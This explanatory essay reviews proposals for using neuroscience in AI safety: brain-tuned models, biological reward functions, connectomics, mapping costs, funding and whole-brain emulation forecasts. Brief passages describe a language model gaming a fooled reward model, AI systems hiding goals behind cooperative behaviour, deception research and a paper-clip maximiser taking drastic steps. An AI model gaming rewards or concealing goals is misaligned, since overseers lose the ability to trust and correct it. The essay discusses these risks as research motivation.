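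On colour photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank and then disappeared as the team added noise to the measurements of its activity. This is a serious problem because real neurons are noisy. A twin might average the noise away, but it is itself an artificial network, usually fitted to ordinary pictures, so it may have adversarial examples of its own. Mineault and colleagues therefore want laboratories to record how neurons respond to doctored pictures. They describe the direct path from neural data to robustness as "rather narrow" and put more hope in discovering the principles behind the brain's robustness.

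Later work has not removed the need for a better defence. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time against a network trained on the standard ImageNet photographs, and 25.8% and 28.6% of the time against two networks also trained on a larger version of the collection. The networks differed in design, so the extra data may not have caused the higher rates, but it did not make the networks safe from attack.

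*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports a benefit from variability, the tendency of neurons to respond differently to the same input. This is compatible with the roadmap's finding about noise, because noise in the recordings hides the pattern that a student should copy, whereas variation inside the student can make it rely on features that survive small changes. If the benefit of variation inside the student holds up, developers could use it without new neural recordings, applying a principle learned from the brain instead of copying its activity.

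### Brain recordings as a training signal

Developers usually train models on what people write and which answers they prefer, but preferences are little guide to the reasoning behind them. Mineault and colleagues suggest fine-tuning AI models (training existing models further) on data about how people reach their decisions. They hope this will help most with things people find hard to explain or may misreport, such as moral judgements, trust and the intention to deceive.

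Some of this work requires no brain recordings. In one experiment, researchers collected people's judgements about which pictures in a set of three were most alike. They trained a teacher model on those judgements, used it to produce many more, and fine-tuned vision models on them. The models then learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar pictures. In another experiment, people clicked on the important parts of images. A network trained to attend to the same parts relied less on fragile details and was harder to fool.

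For language, the main method is "brain-tuning", which Moussa and colleagues tested on three families of speech models in 2024. People listen to stories while a functional MRI scanner tracks blood flow in their brains. Researchers play the same audio to a speech model, average its internal outputs and add a layer that predicts activity at each point of the scan (*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, 2025). Training adjusts this layer and the model's later stages to reduce the squared difference between prediction and scan, while the part that extracts basic sound features stays fixed. Moussa and colleagues found that their models improved at tasks that depend on meaning and relied less on low-level features of sound.

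These early models learned from one listener at a time. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained models on several people together, so fitting them to brain responses took one-fifth as much scanning. The match between models and brains improved by up to 50%, and the benefit carried over to new datasets. In 2026, *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* found that training on fMRI scans, which track blood flow, also improved predictions of the much faster electrical activity recorded directly from the brain. *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict responses to speech with few or no examples to adapt to.

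The method therefore works technically, and what the models learn is not specific to one listener or one machine, but the results concern speech. A model that predicts the auditory cortex more accurately may understand a sentence better, but that is no reason to think it more honest. The closest thing to a safety test in the roadmap is an attempt to fine-tune large language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, which found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, which is plausible, but the proposal still has no positive result on the questions that motivate it.

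Asking people questions can also yield information faster than recording their brains. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, and many other kinds of behaviour about 10. In the roadmap's survey of brain-computer interfaces, the best result was about 13 bits a second from electrodes inside the brain and about 7 from functional MRI. Scanning costs far more than an online questionnaire. Because the recordings are noisy, Mineault and colleagues recommend collecting tens or preferably hundreds of hours per person.

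The roadmap concludes that researchers should first identify a use for which neural data works better than behavioural data. The obvious candidate is obtaining information that people cannot or will not give, but the training signal is then difficult to check. To teach a model which brain activity accompanies deceit, for example, researchers need cases in which they already know that someone was deceiving, and deceit staged for a scanner may differ from real deceit.

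### Goals and instincts from biology

Fine-tuning on brain data would change how an AI system represents the world or makes decisions, while training it with loss functions inferred from the brain would change what it tries to achieve. A loss function is the quantity that training reduces, such as the number of wrong labels. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the reward function, which scores outcomes the system should seek. If researchers knew the brain's reward functions, they could give AI the drives behind cooperation and leave out those behind aggression.

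One approach is to train many artificial networks on different tasks and see which becomes most like the brain. That network's task might indicate what the brain is trained to do. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks vision models by their similarity to the brain, but its scores have barely moved in six years, even as the models became much better at recognising objects. The comparison also distinguishes poorly between training goals. One study found that a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people who spoke only English.

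Feather and colleagues offer another explanation for the flat scores. On some classic object recognition tests, the best models already resemble an animal's brain almost as closely as another animal's brain does, so those tests are no longer much help in determining which training goal is right.

A more direct approach uses dopamine. Many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal expected and what it got. In the standard model,

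δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

where δ is the error, r the reward, V the total reward the animal expects from then on, and γ a discount on the future. Rearranging gives

r(t) = δ(t) + V(t) − γV(t+1),

so a researcher who could measure the error and estimate the expectations could work out the reward. Songbirds provide the best example of how the brain computes a learned reward. A young bird memorises its tutor's song. As it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse.

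Human rewards are much harder to reconstruct. They come from many drives at once, weaken as people satisfy those drives, and change over a lifetime. Dopamine neurons also carry more than one kind of signal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, but many different rewards can explain the same choices. Mineault and colleagues call the idea promising but identify obstacles at almost every stage, including a lack of data on the social instincts that matter most for safety.

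The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a way to avoid part of this difficulty. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which he estimates makes up 96% of its volume and which starts out with almost no knowledge, and a small steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which provides innate drives. He argues that researchers can ignore most of the complexity of an adult brain and should work out the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and install them in AGI.

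The idea also fits the way AI has developed. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recalls Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with enough data and computing power beat hand-crafted designs, including those based on brains. The essay argues that AI developers can still learn something from the brain's training signals. A training signal doesn't need a brain-like architecture, so developers could in principle add one to whatever kind of network works best.

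Zador's evolutionary curriculum would produce suitable drives and instincts by repeating the process that created them. AI systems would first learn to move and sense, then to hunt and escape, and later to cooperate and use tools. He hopes to avoid "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make, such as calling a cow a camel because it is standing on sand. An animal whose ancestors had to spot predators against changing backgrounds would be unlikely to make that mistake.

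The system would pass what it learned to the next generation through an artificial genome. A human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while a full list of the brain's connections might take 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as many. The genome can therefore encode only general rules for wiring a brain. Zador thinks a similar bottleneck would make AI keep broadly useful solutions and discard odd ones. Experiments with small networks suggest that such compression can help them generalise.

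He illustrates the value of intermediate stages with a search problem. A solution that depends on 20 yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. If four known waypoints divide the search into five stages of four choices each, a searcher examines at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80. The saving depends on knowing the right waypoints, and the fossil record does not provide them in a form a programmer could use.

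Zador calls the intended result "AI domestication" and compares it to how people and dogs cooperate through similar social instincts. His proposal is a plan, and he reports no test of a complete curriculum. The curriculum includes predators, prey and competition, and evolution produced ambush, deceit and fighting over mates as well as cooperation. Dogs are friendly because people bred friendly animals for thousands of years, so an AI's safety would have to come from selection as much as from shared ancestry.

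### Systems that people can examine

Developers need a way to check whether a system has the goals they tried to give it. A cognitive architecture is a formal account of how a mind represents its surroundings, reasons and acts, with separate modules for functions such as perception and memory. Engineers can inspect each module and the information passed between modules, which is much harder in an ordinary neural network.

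Psychologists have usually built such models by hand for a narrow task. The roadmap proposes automating this work with three large models. The first would learn to predict people's behaviour in many experiments. The second would write short programs that explain the behaviour, with explicit assumptions and probabilities. The third would estimate the answers those programs imply, using limited computing power as people do. There is some support for the first model, since another team has already fine-tuned a language model on data from 160 psychology tasks and used it to simulate people's choices.

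The contributors consider the whole system "within reach of today's technology" if someone pays for the data and engineering. They prefer tasks on which people do much better than AI, because the gap suggests that humans have useful built-in assumptions. The number of such tasks shrinks as ordinary AI improves. Their programs would also use large neural networks as components, and a clear program does not make those networks transparent. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which discusses systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, notes that checking learned components against formal requirements is notoriously difficult. Guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or a lot of computation.

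Researchers can also examine existing AI systems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has much in common with neuroscience. In one early success, researchers found units in an image classifier that responded to curves. They tested the units with curves at different angles, as physiologists do with neurons in the visual cortex, and then built a similar circuit by hand to check their explanation.

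Most units in language models are harder to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. Estimates of the share with a single clear meaning range from zero to 35%. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders, a method with roots in theories of vision, to separate the mixed activity into more understandable features. They can also strengthen a feature to see what changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude kept bringing up the bridge in conversations. Researchers could use the same technique to suppress flattery or dangerous answers.

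Mineault and colleagues regard interpretability as a clear case of neuroscience helping AI safety, but they question how much more neuroscience can contribute. AI researchers can read every connection in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, so they have little use for methods designed to get the most from a few noisy recordings. They may also have already absorbed neuroscience's best ideas. The roadmap suggests that AI interpretability may now help brain research more than brain research helps it.

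### "Are Humans Safe?"

The comparative-safety case began with the hope that a copied human would have human values. In a box headed "Are Humans Safe?", Mineault and colleagues reject copying as a general solution because people fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. Choosing an admirable person such as Gandhi would not settle which values to preserve. An imperfect copy might behave in unintended ways, and even an accurate one could change in new surroundings, as the different lives of identical twins suggest. They propose selecting useful properties instead, especially robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want).

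Copying only selected parts of the brain makes the argument easier to accept, since nobody has to defend the whole of human nature. But it gives up the main advantage of emulation, that builders could copy a person's values without understanding them. Selective copying only works if researchers can identify the relevant mechanism, separate it from the rest of the brain and show that it still works in a machine. In The Transmitter, Mineault acknowledges that many of the aspects of cognition most relevant to safety are "poorly characterized", including how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate other minds in order to cooperate.

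Some drives may be separable. Neuroscientists have traced areas of the mouse brain that regulate the need for company, and if Byrnes is right, much of what makes people social starts in a small part of the brain. But adult cooperation requires much more than an innate drive. A person who keeps a promise to a stranger has to understand what a promise is, imagine the stranger's disappointment and care about it. Only the caring looks like a drive, and even that must somehow connect to concepts the person has learned. An artificial network may represent other people differently, so a transplanted drive could become attached to the wrong thing. For example, a reward for seeing people smile is easier to satisfy with pictures of smiles than by being kind.

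Copying only some of the brain's traits can also separate traits that are safe only together. Participants at Foresight's 2024 workshop feared a system with theory of mind but no concern for others. Extracting theory of mind first, because it is easier to measure, would make a system more capable without necessarily making it kinder.

Caution seems simpler, because part of it may depend on the shape of the reward. Mineault and colleagues discuss the familiar thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paper clips. If its reward is the number of clips n, another clip is always worth making. Many biological rewards are homeostatic, meaning that they fade once the animal has enough. A simple version for the paper-clip maker would be

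R = −(n − n*)²,

which is highest at the target n* and falls if the system makes too many. It would have no reason to make an endless supply. It might still take drastic steps to guard its clips or to make sure that it had counted them correctly, and it would care no more about people than before. Animals avoid extremes partly because many drives compete for their time. A designer who copies one drive loses that protection, and one who copies them all has to find the right balance among them, which is among the things neuroscientists do not yet understand.

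Robust perception is the easiest of the selected properties to define and test, but its effect on safety depends on the system's goals. It makes a system with a good goal safer if the system would otherwise misread the world, as when a self-driving car recognises a child in a snowstorm. It also helps a system with a bad goal pursue that goal, so it would not have made the paper-clip maker less dangerous.

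An important exception arises when developers use one network to train or monitor another, as they often do. A language model may learn from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate its answers. If the reward model is easy to fool, the language model can earn high scores for answers that people would dislike, and training will encourage it to do so. A more robust reward model would make the goal more reliable, and a monitor for dangerous behaviour would benefit in the same way. But the measured gains come from classifiers of photographs, and nobody has shown that data from a monkey's visual cortex would help a network judge whether an answer is honest.

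### Reactions and the problem of speed

On LessWrong, Mineault and colleagues concede the "common and justified criticism" that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to influence AI. By their own figures, the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months, far faster than the number of neurons that researchers can record. They reply that neuroscience could move much faster with coordinated funding, and that the money would help medicine and brain science even if it did little for AI safety. The second point is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but a donor concerned only with AI safety would still have to compare the likely safety benefit with that of other research.

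Neuroscientists have taken up some of the roadmap's methods, though mostly for other purposes. The brain-tuning papers of 2025 and 2026 are mainly meant to improve models of how people process speech. Zador also helped lead another roadmap, published in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026). It concentrates on embodiment, learning and energy efficiency. Those subjects overlap with safety, since an embodied system that learns from a few examples may fail less often in unfamiliar places, but people would also want progress on them for commercial reasons.

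In *Building AI Neuroscience*, Mineault (2026) still describes the field as slow, with some projects taking students and postdoctoral researchers a decade. He asks whether AI agents that read papers, propose hypotheses and write analysis code could speed it up. They could probably shorten the analysis considerably, but they would do less for experiments that depend on surgery, healthy animals and hours of recording. The order of the plan is also awkward, because researchers would rely on capable AI agents to discover the principles that are supposed to make such agents safe.

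## Paying for brain mapping as safety work

Researchers who want to give AI the brain's social drives must first find them, and a connectome could help with that even if nobody ever ran it as an emulation. Neuroscientists would use it as a circuit diagram, tracing the connections into the cells that signal reward to work out what makes those cells fire. They would then try to write a similar reward function for an AI system. Since 2023, a few researchers have cited this prospect when seeking funding from people who worry about AI.

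### Byrnes's case for connectomics

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means a threat to humanity's survival), Byrnes (2023) concluded that faster brain mapping would make the arrival of AGI safer because of the order in which discoveries would probably come.

He wants scientists to understand the rewards that come from the steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, long before they understand how the cortex and the other learning regions work. If they learn these in the opposite order, engineers could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate.

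Neuroscience is following that opposite order. According to Byrnes, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, and seldom how its brain calculated the reward. He also considers the cortex easier to understand, because its design is fairly uniform, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Few people measure those circuits unless they are relevant to a disease, as hunger circuits are to obesity.

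Byrnes expects connectomics to reveal more about the hypothalamus than about the cortex. A scan of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, much as a language model's parameters record what it learned in training, and gives only indirect evidence about the learning algorithm. A scan of the hypothalamus would show its specialised circuits directly. He also thinks another map of the cortex would add little, because scientists have already published so much about its structure.

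Byrnes does not claim that a map would be enough, since researchers would still have to interpret it and run follow-up experiments. They would also want to know which cells release and detect neuropeptides, and they would prefer maps of human brains, because our social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. Another benefit of complete human maps is that they might allow emulation to follow soon after brain-like AGI instead of long after it. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites Byrnes and allows that connectomics could be an exception to its argument.

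The order of discoveries about the brain mattered so much to Byrnes because he expected language models and their successors to level off before they could radically transform the world. That assumption now looks less plausible than when he made it. If AGI comes from language models, a map of the hypothalamus will help only if what researchers learn from it about reward also applies to those models.

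### Can social instincts be separated from learning?

In MICrONS, a project to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, researchers found types of inhibitory neuron that connect only to certain other types. Zimmer (2025), in The New York Times, quotes a Harvard biophysicist who welcomed the discovery of such "wiring rules". These rules belong to the general design of the cortex rather than to one animal's memories. But they do not show how synapses change with experience, so Byrnes is still right that the learning algorithm is hard to see in a single map.

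Innate circuits would be easier to find by comparing maps of many brains, since wiring that all of them share is less likely to be learned. But the same comparison would also separate what is innate from what is learned in the cortex. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) proposes making mouse maps routine so that scientists can compare brains at different stages of development. Maps of brains from young to old would be good evidence about how a brain learns.

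The views of Adam Marblestone, an ally of Byrnes, point to another difficulty. Marblestone heads Convergent Research, which sets up non-profit research organisations, and wrote the Asterisk essay on the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience. The theme of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, is that the brain owes its success more to its reward functions than to its architecture, and that these functions may explain how it learns so much from so little. If so, the supposedly safe half of the brain also holds something AI developers would want regardless of safety, and a scientist looking for the source of compassion might find the source of efficient learning.

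Advocates of brain mapping advertise benefits to AI beyond safety. Payne writes that a mouse connectome might bring AI abilities such as continual learning and energy efficiency, as well as better safety. CUHP's *The Connectome for Beginners*, a British case for mapping the mouse brain, says connectomics could "revolutionise AI". These promotional claims are poor evidence of what a map would contain, but they indicate what many of its users would look for.

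Byrnes's distinction is therefore most convincing for a small number of maps focused on the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is much less convincing for cheap, routine mapping of whole brains, which is the goal of the field's leading organisations.

### E11 Bio and protein barcodes

Andrew Payne runs E11 Bio, which Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* dates to 2021. It is a focused research organisation, a non-profit that employs a full-time team to build one tool in a limited time. At Foresight's 2024 workshop, Rao reports, Payne described three uses of connectomics for AI safety:

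- Brain-inspired AGI could borrow the circuits behind social instincts, which is close to Byrnes's argument.
- Whole brain emulation would have fewer unknown parameters to fit, because a map fixes which neurons connect.
- Brain-computer interfaces could keep people involved in the search for ways to align AGI, and a map might guide their design.

Payne thought all this could produce results within a decade. The link to interfaces is the weakest, since researchers who know where to connect an implant must still work out what to send through it.

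E11 Bio's own contribution is a barcoding method called PRISM. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers swelled the tissue fivefold and stained it in seven rounds, which revealed 18 barcode proteins and five synaptic proteins.

While tracing fibres, the software compared the barcodes of neighbouring points, and a sudden difference suggested a boundary between two cells. This step alone let it follow a fibre four times as far before making an error. It then averaged the barcode along each fragment and joined nearby fragments whose barcodes matched. Together, the two steps gave the eightfold improvement in accuracy.

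Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 different barcodes, but this overstates how well they tell neurons apart. Each protein appeared in only about a fifth of the cells. If the proteins occur independently, the chance that two random neurons match is roughly

(0.2² + 0.8²)¹⁸ ≈ 0.001.

In a mouse brain of 70 million neurons, each neuron would then have about 68,000 doubles. Software can ignore the distant ones, but a long fibre passes many cells. Payne and colleagues suggest using twice as many proteins, which by the same calculation would leave each neuron with about 65 doubles.

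The test also covered only 0.01 cubic millimetres, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and the accuracy figures apply only to neurons that had taken up the viruses. To produce full connectomics, E11 Bio would have to combine the barcodes with a stain that shows every cell. In December 2024, Payne planned to increase both the volume and the variety of barcodes about tenfold a year and to map a whole mouse brain within five years. In November 2026, E11 Bio's *Careers* page listed jobs improving its gels and microscopy and managing petabytes of images, so the organisation was still developing its mapping process.

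### What a mouse connectome would cost

The standard budget comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, which the British health charity Wellcome published in 2023. The plan was to image a mouse brain by running about 20 electron microscopes for five years. Schons gives the Wellcome estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne's version of the budget adds $800 million for software to align the images and trace the neurons.

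Proofreading is so expensive because it would take about 100,000 person-years, roughly 3,000 times the labour that went into the fly map, for a brain with about 500 times as many neurons. Dividing the total cost by that labour gives $70,000 to $210,000 per proofreader per year, which is reasonable for skilled work. The estimate may be too low. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for 70 million neurons.

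The table starts from Wellcome's budget, using the top of its range for imaging costs, then applies, one after another, the savings that developers of newer methods expect. PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, is meant to reduce proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio expects to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper and imaging ten times cheaper.

| | Imaging | Aligning and tracing | Proofreading | Total |
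|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's budget | $300m | $800m | $7–21bn | $8.1–22.1bn |
| With 80 times less proofreading | $300m | $800m | $88–263m | $1.2–1.4bn |
| With cheaper tracing as well | $300m | $8–80m | $88–263m | $400–640m |
| With cheaper imaging as well | $30m | $8–80m | $88–263m | $130–370m |

Proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of Wellcome's total, so even free microscopes would barely change it. Savings elsewhere matter much only after automation has removed most of the proofreading labour. The eightfold gain from barcodes would not be enough by itself, because proofreading would still cost $0.9–2.6 billion even if the labour fell in proportion.

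Recent estimates from people in the field are similar to the table's bottom row or lower. Schons suggests about $100 million in one place and the low hundreds of millions in another, with later mouse maps costing tens of millions each. The high-fidelity working group at the 2024 workshop estimated $30–400 million. Payne thinks further maps might eventually cost as little as $10 million. All these figures depend on nearly automatic proofreading, which nobody has demonstrated on a whole mammalian brain, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The table also combines savings from different methods, which may not add up as fully as it assumes. Storage is extra, and Payne estimates that keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they arrived.

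### Five brains for $150 million

In August 2025 Marblestone and Payne used the argument to ask Congress for an extra $30 million a year for the National Science Foundation over five years. Their proposal, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, appeared in a collection from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A new focused research organisation would spend $50 million on equipment and $100 million on running costs, and would publish five complete brain maps.

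The brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies somewhat like those of ants. Researchers hope to compare the animals' wiring to find the circuits that make some mammals more sociable than others. Marblestone and Payne argue that present training methods shape an AI system's outward behaviour but may leave its hidden goals unchanged, as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative. A better understanding of the circuits behind real cooperation might help developers design the rewards used in training.

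The comparison would be hard to interpret because only one brain would be mapped for each species apart from the mouse. A vole's wiring might differ from a mouse's because voles form pairs, because the two species differ in diet or senses, or because the mapped vole was unusual. Even individual worms differ in their wiring. The maps could suggest which circuits to investigate, but scientists would then have to test those circuits by switching them on and off in living animals.

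The timetable is ambitious. In its first year the organisation would release a map of ten cubic millimetres, which is a thousand times the volume of E11 Bio's published test. It would release a map of a whole mouse brain by the end of its second year. Comparatively little of the plan concerns alignment directly. AI laboratories would get an online viewer, and alignment researchers would join a public hackathon in the fourth year to search for useful circuits. If Byrnes is right about how much interpretation a map needs, the plan devotes too little effort to interpretation and starts it too late.

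Marblestone and Payne also have an interest in the outcome, since the new body would be a sibling of E11 Bio and would use similar technology. Their case for public funding is stronger than their case that brain mapping would improve AI safety, and it does not depend on AI. An open map benefits everybody, so no company could recover the cost of making one, and academic laboratories are badly suited to a five-year engineering project.

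### Safety money and neuroscience money

Foresight Institute's grant programme, which began in 2023, is the clearest example of funding neurotechnology for AI safety. According to Rao, its neurotechnology criteria cover interfaces that help people improve their thinking or keep up with AGI, emulations that would be easier to align than other AI, cheaper low-fidelity emulations, and "other approaches in this area". In its 2025 call for proposals, Foresight asked applicants to show a clear path towards AI that is safer, easier to interpret and more compatible with people.

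The funded projects vary in how closely they relate to AI safety. One, which is plainly safety research, tests whether AI systems deceive less when they represent themselves and others in similar ways. Another would measure how each neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs, in the hope of informing emulation. A third is developing silicon nanoparticles that make living brain tissue scatter less light. Its published description explains how this would help scientists understand mammalian brains, but not how it would make AI safer.

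Foresight also announced two larger schemes in 2024: a proposed $20 million programme of fast grants with a grand prize for emulation, and a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse. It was still seeking donors for the first and promised details of the second within months. It is unclear whether either opened. The 2025 call invites proposals for low-fidelity emulation but does not mention a prize.

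The Amaranth Foundation, which employed the lead writers of the NeuroAI roadmap, is harder to classify. Its founder's money has also gone to E11 Bio, which describes itself as philanthropically funded. E11 Bio's technology has many uses, and the organization presents its work differently to different audiences. Payne mentions safer AI alongside brain disorders and simulation, whereas Biocom's *A Journey of Discovery*, written for the biotechnology industry, presents the same project as a response to Parkinson's, Alzheimer's and epilepsy. Both descriptions can be true, but a donor to E11 Bio is not necessarily giving for the sake of AI safety.

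Most of the money for connectomics comes from public bodies with aims other than AI safety. MICrONS was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*, its former manager speaks of mapping brains on the scale "necessary to understand intelligence". The US National Institutes of Health held workshops on mapping a whole mouse brain years before Byrnes wrote, as NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series* (2021) records. In 2023 it launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes publicly funded work with the same goal. After discussing memory and disease, it raises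 the possibility of learning from brains to make "better AI".

New money still goes mainly to biology. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) interviews Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the fly connectome. He is now setting up a service for biologists who lack access to electron microscopes, and wants to do many small comparative projects instead of another enormous one. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leaders of the field, look forward to better simulations and to finding signs of disease in the brain's wiring. Supporters of the safety argument may benefit from this work, but its budget is not evidence that funders accept their argument.

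### Could safety funders do better elsewhere?

A donor who cares only about AI safety has good reasons to spend the money on something else. For a map to reduce the danger, scientists have to finish it in time, find the right circuits in it and turn them into a reward function that works in a machine, and AI companies then have to adopt the result. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success, the plan would succeed one time in sixteen. The money needed to map one mammalian brain could instead fund thirty projects like the one on prosocial agents from the 2024 workshop. Researchers on such projects could also start testing AI systems immediately, whereas a mapping team would first have to install microscopes.

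Schons has come to partly share this objection. He writes that he took up brain emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, but that the speed of AI development has made him less sure it would help. He now puts more weight on its value for science and medicine. A safety donor's money may also add little, since governments already intend to map the mouse brain and may do so without it.

Defenders reply that the field is small and neglected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate on their project page that fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation. One good engineer or a modest grant can make a visible difference there, whereas funders have usually already backed the best ideas in a popular field. This is a fair reason to look closely at the proposals, but it does not show that they would work, since a field may also be small because most experts think it unpromising.

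The figure also describes emulation, and connectomics is a much larger field. The group that completed the fly map alone had 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The part that Byrnes cares about most, the circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem that make animals sociable, does seem neglected. A safety funder could pay to map those regions first, with their neuropeptides and receptors, and employ people to interpret the maps. This would cost much less than mapping five whole brains and would be less likely to duplicate what health agencies are doing anyway. It would also test Byrnes's premise, since researchers could see whether they learned more from such a map about social behaviour than about building better learning machines.

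## Whether emulation could arrive in time

Scientists can study the circuits behind social behaviour without building an emulation. But emulated people cannot oversee AI training or do alignment research until they exist, and by then AI may already be beyond anyone's control. Since 2023, several people have estimated when emulation could arrive and how much it would cost, and the earliest of those dates are now close.

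### The forecasts

Nectome's speaker at the first Foresight workshop, in May 2023, made the most optimistic forecast, that someone might upload a human brain within five years. The speaker argued that if transformers, the neural networks behind language models, could learn the structure of human language, they might also learn to interpret the structure of brain tissue. The speaker expected a scan of every synapse to take a year and cost less than $100 million, and recommended practising on simpler brains first.

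Logan Collins of Washington University was nearly as hopeful about scanning. According to the Foresight Institute, he proposed swelling the brain to four times its width and imaging it with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. One dedicated beamline might image a human brain in about a year. Participants in the 2024 workshop estimated that it would cost $10–20 million to build. But Collins's voxels were 300 nanometres across in the swollen tissue, or 75 nanometres in the original, which is wider than the thinnest nerve fibres, at about 50 nanometres. With 15-nanometre voxels, the scan would have 125 times as many and take more than a century at the same rate. Collins acknowledged that tracing might need smaller voxels and more time.

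David Dalrymple asked how uploading could succeed on a ten-year AI timeline, so 2033 is his plan's deadline, not a prediction. At the same meeting, Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. Sandberg had earlier given 2064 as his median date for emulation, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

In 2024 the workshop's participants estimated costs and times for each pathway. Rao describes the results as ballpark figures that not everyone agreed on. For high-fidelity emulation, participants estimated about ten years to develop the imaging and the structure-to-function translation, and about five to construct the first emulation. The workshop's summary gives a total of ten years rather than fifteen, so it seems to assume that the two stages overlap. Participants expected low-fidelity emulation to be much quicker: four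 years for a mouse, five or six years and $100 million for a macaque, and seven years for a human.

The small groups that had studied each pathway were less confident. The high-fidelity group expected human data in five to fifteen years. The low-fidelity group said a comprehensive human model could take up to twenty years, almost three times the figure in the summary.

Schons published the most careful of the recent forecasts in 2026. He thinks researchers could produce an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

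| Forecast | What counts as success | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectome's speaker, 2023 | An uploaded human brain | By 2028 | Under $100 million for the scan |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | An uploaded human brain | By 2033, as a deadline | Not given |
| Workshop, 2024, high-fidelity | A human connectome with working neurons, running efficiently | About 2034 | $2–4 billion |
| Workshop, 2024, low-fidelity mouse | A model fitted to a mouse's recorded activity and behaviour | About 2028 | At least $20 million |
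| Workshop, 2024, low-fidelity human | The same for a human | About 2031 | $1–2 billion |
| Survey of 312 neuroscientists, 2024 | An emulated human, at even odds | 2125 | Not given |
| Schons, 2026, small brain | An accurate, well-tested model of a fly or young fish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million |
| Schons, 2026, mouse | A first convincing model of a generic mouse brain | 2030s | About $1 billion |
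| Schons, 2026, human | A first model of a generic human brain | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

The dates range over a century partly because the forecasters were predicting different things. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. The comparative-safety case depends on copying a particular person, and he gives no date for that.

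Schons's cost estimate for a human emulation also assumes large savings that nobody has yet achieved. In the same essay, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, which is more than he expects the whole emulation to cost. To complete the project for $30 billion, researchers could spend no more than 35 cents on each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

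### Which forecasts can already be judged

The Nectome speaker's forecast, which runs until May 2028, is almost certainly wrong. A year-long scan would have to begin by spring 2027, after successful trials on simpler brains, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The forecast price also looks wrong, since 2026 estimates for the scan alone range from $4 billion, which assumes microscopes that nobody has built, to $100 billion.

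The low-fidelity mouse is also due in 2028. The best mouse model of 2026 forecasts only one second of activity in the visual cortex, and not very accurately, so a model of the whole animal will probably be late. However, the workshop was estimating how long a funded project would take, and Foresight was still looking for donors when it published the figures. The estimate is therefore little help in predicting a calendar year, and if nobody funds the work, missing the date would be weak evidence about whether it was feasible.

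One group at the workshop expected data for a mouse connectome in two to five years. The two-year mark passed in May 2026 without a complete map.

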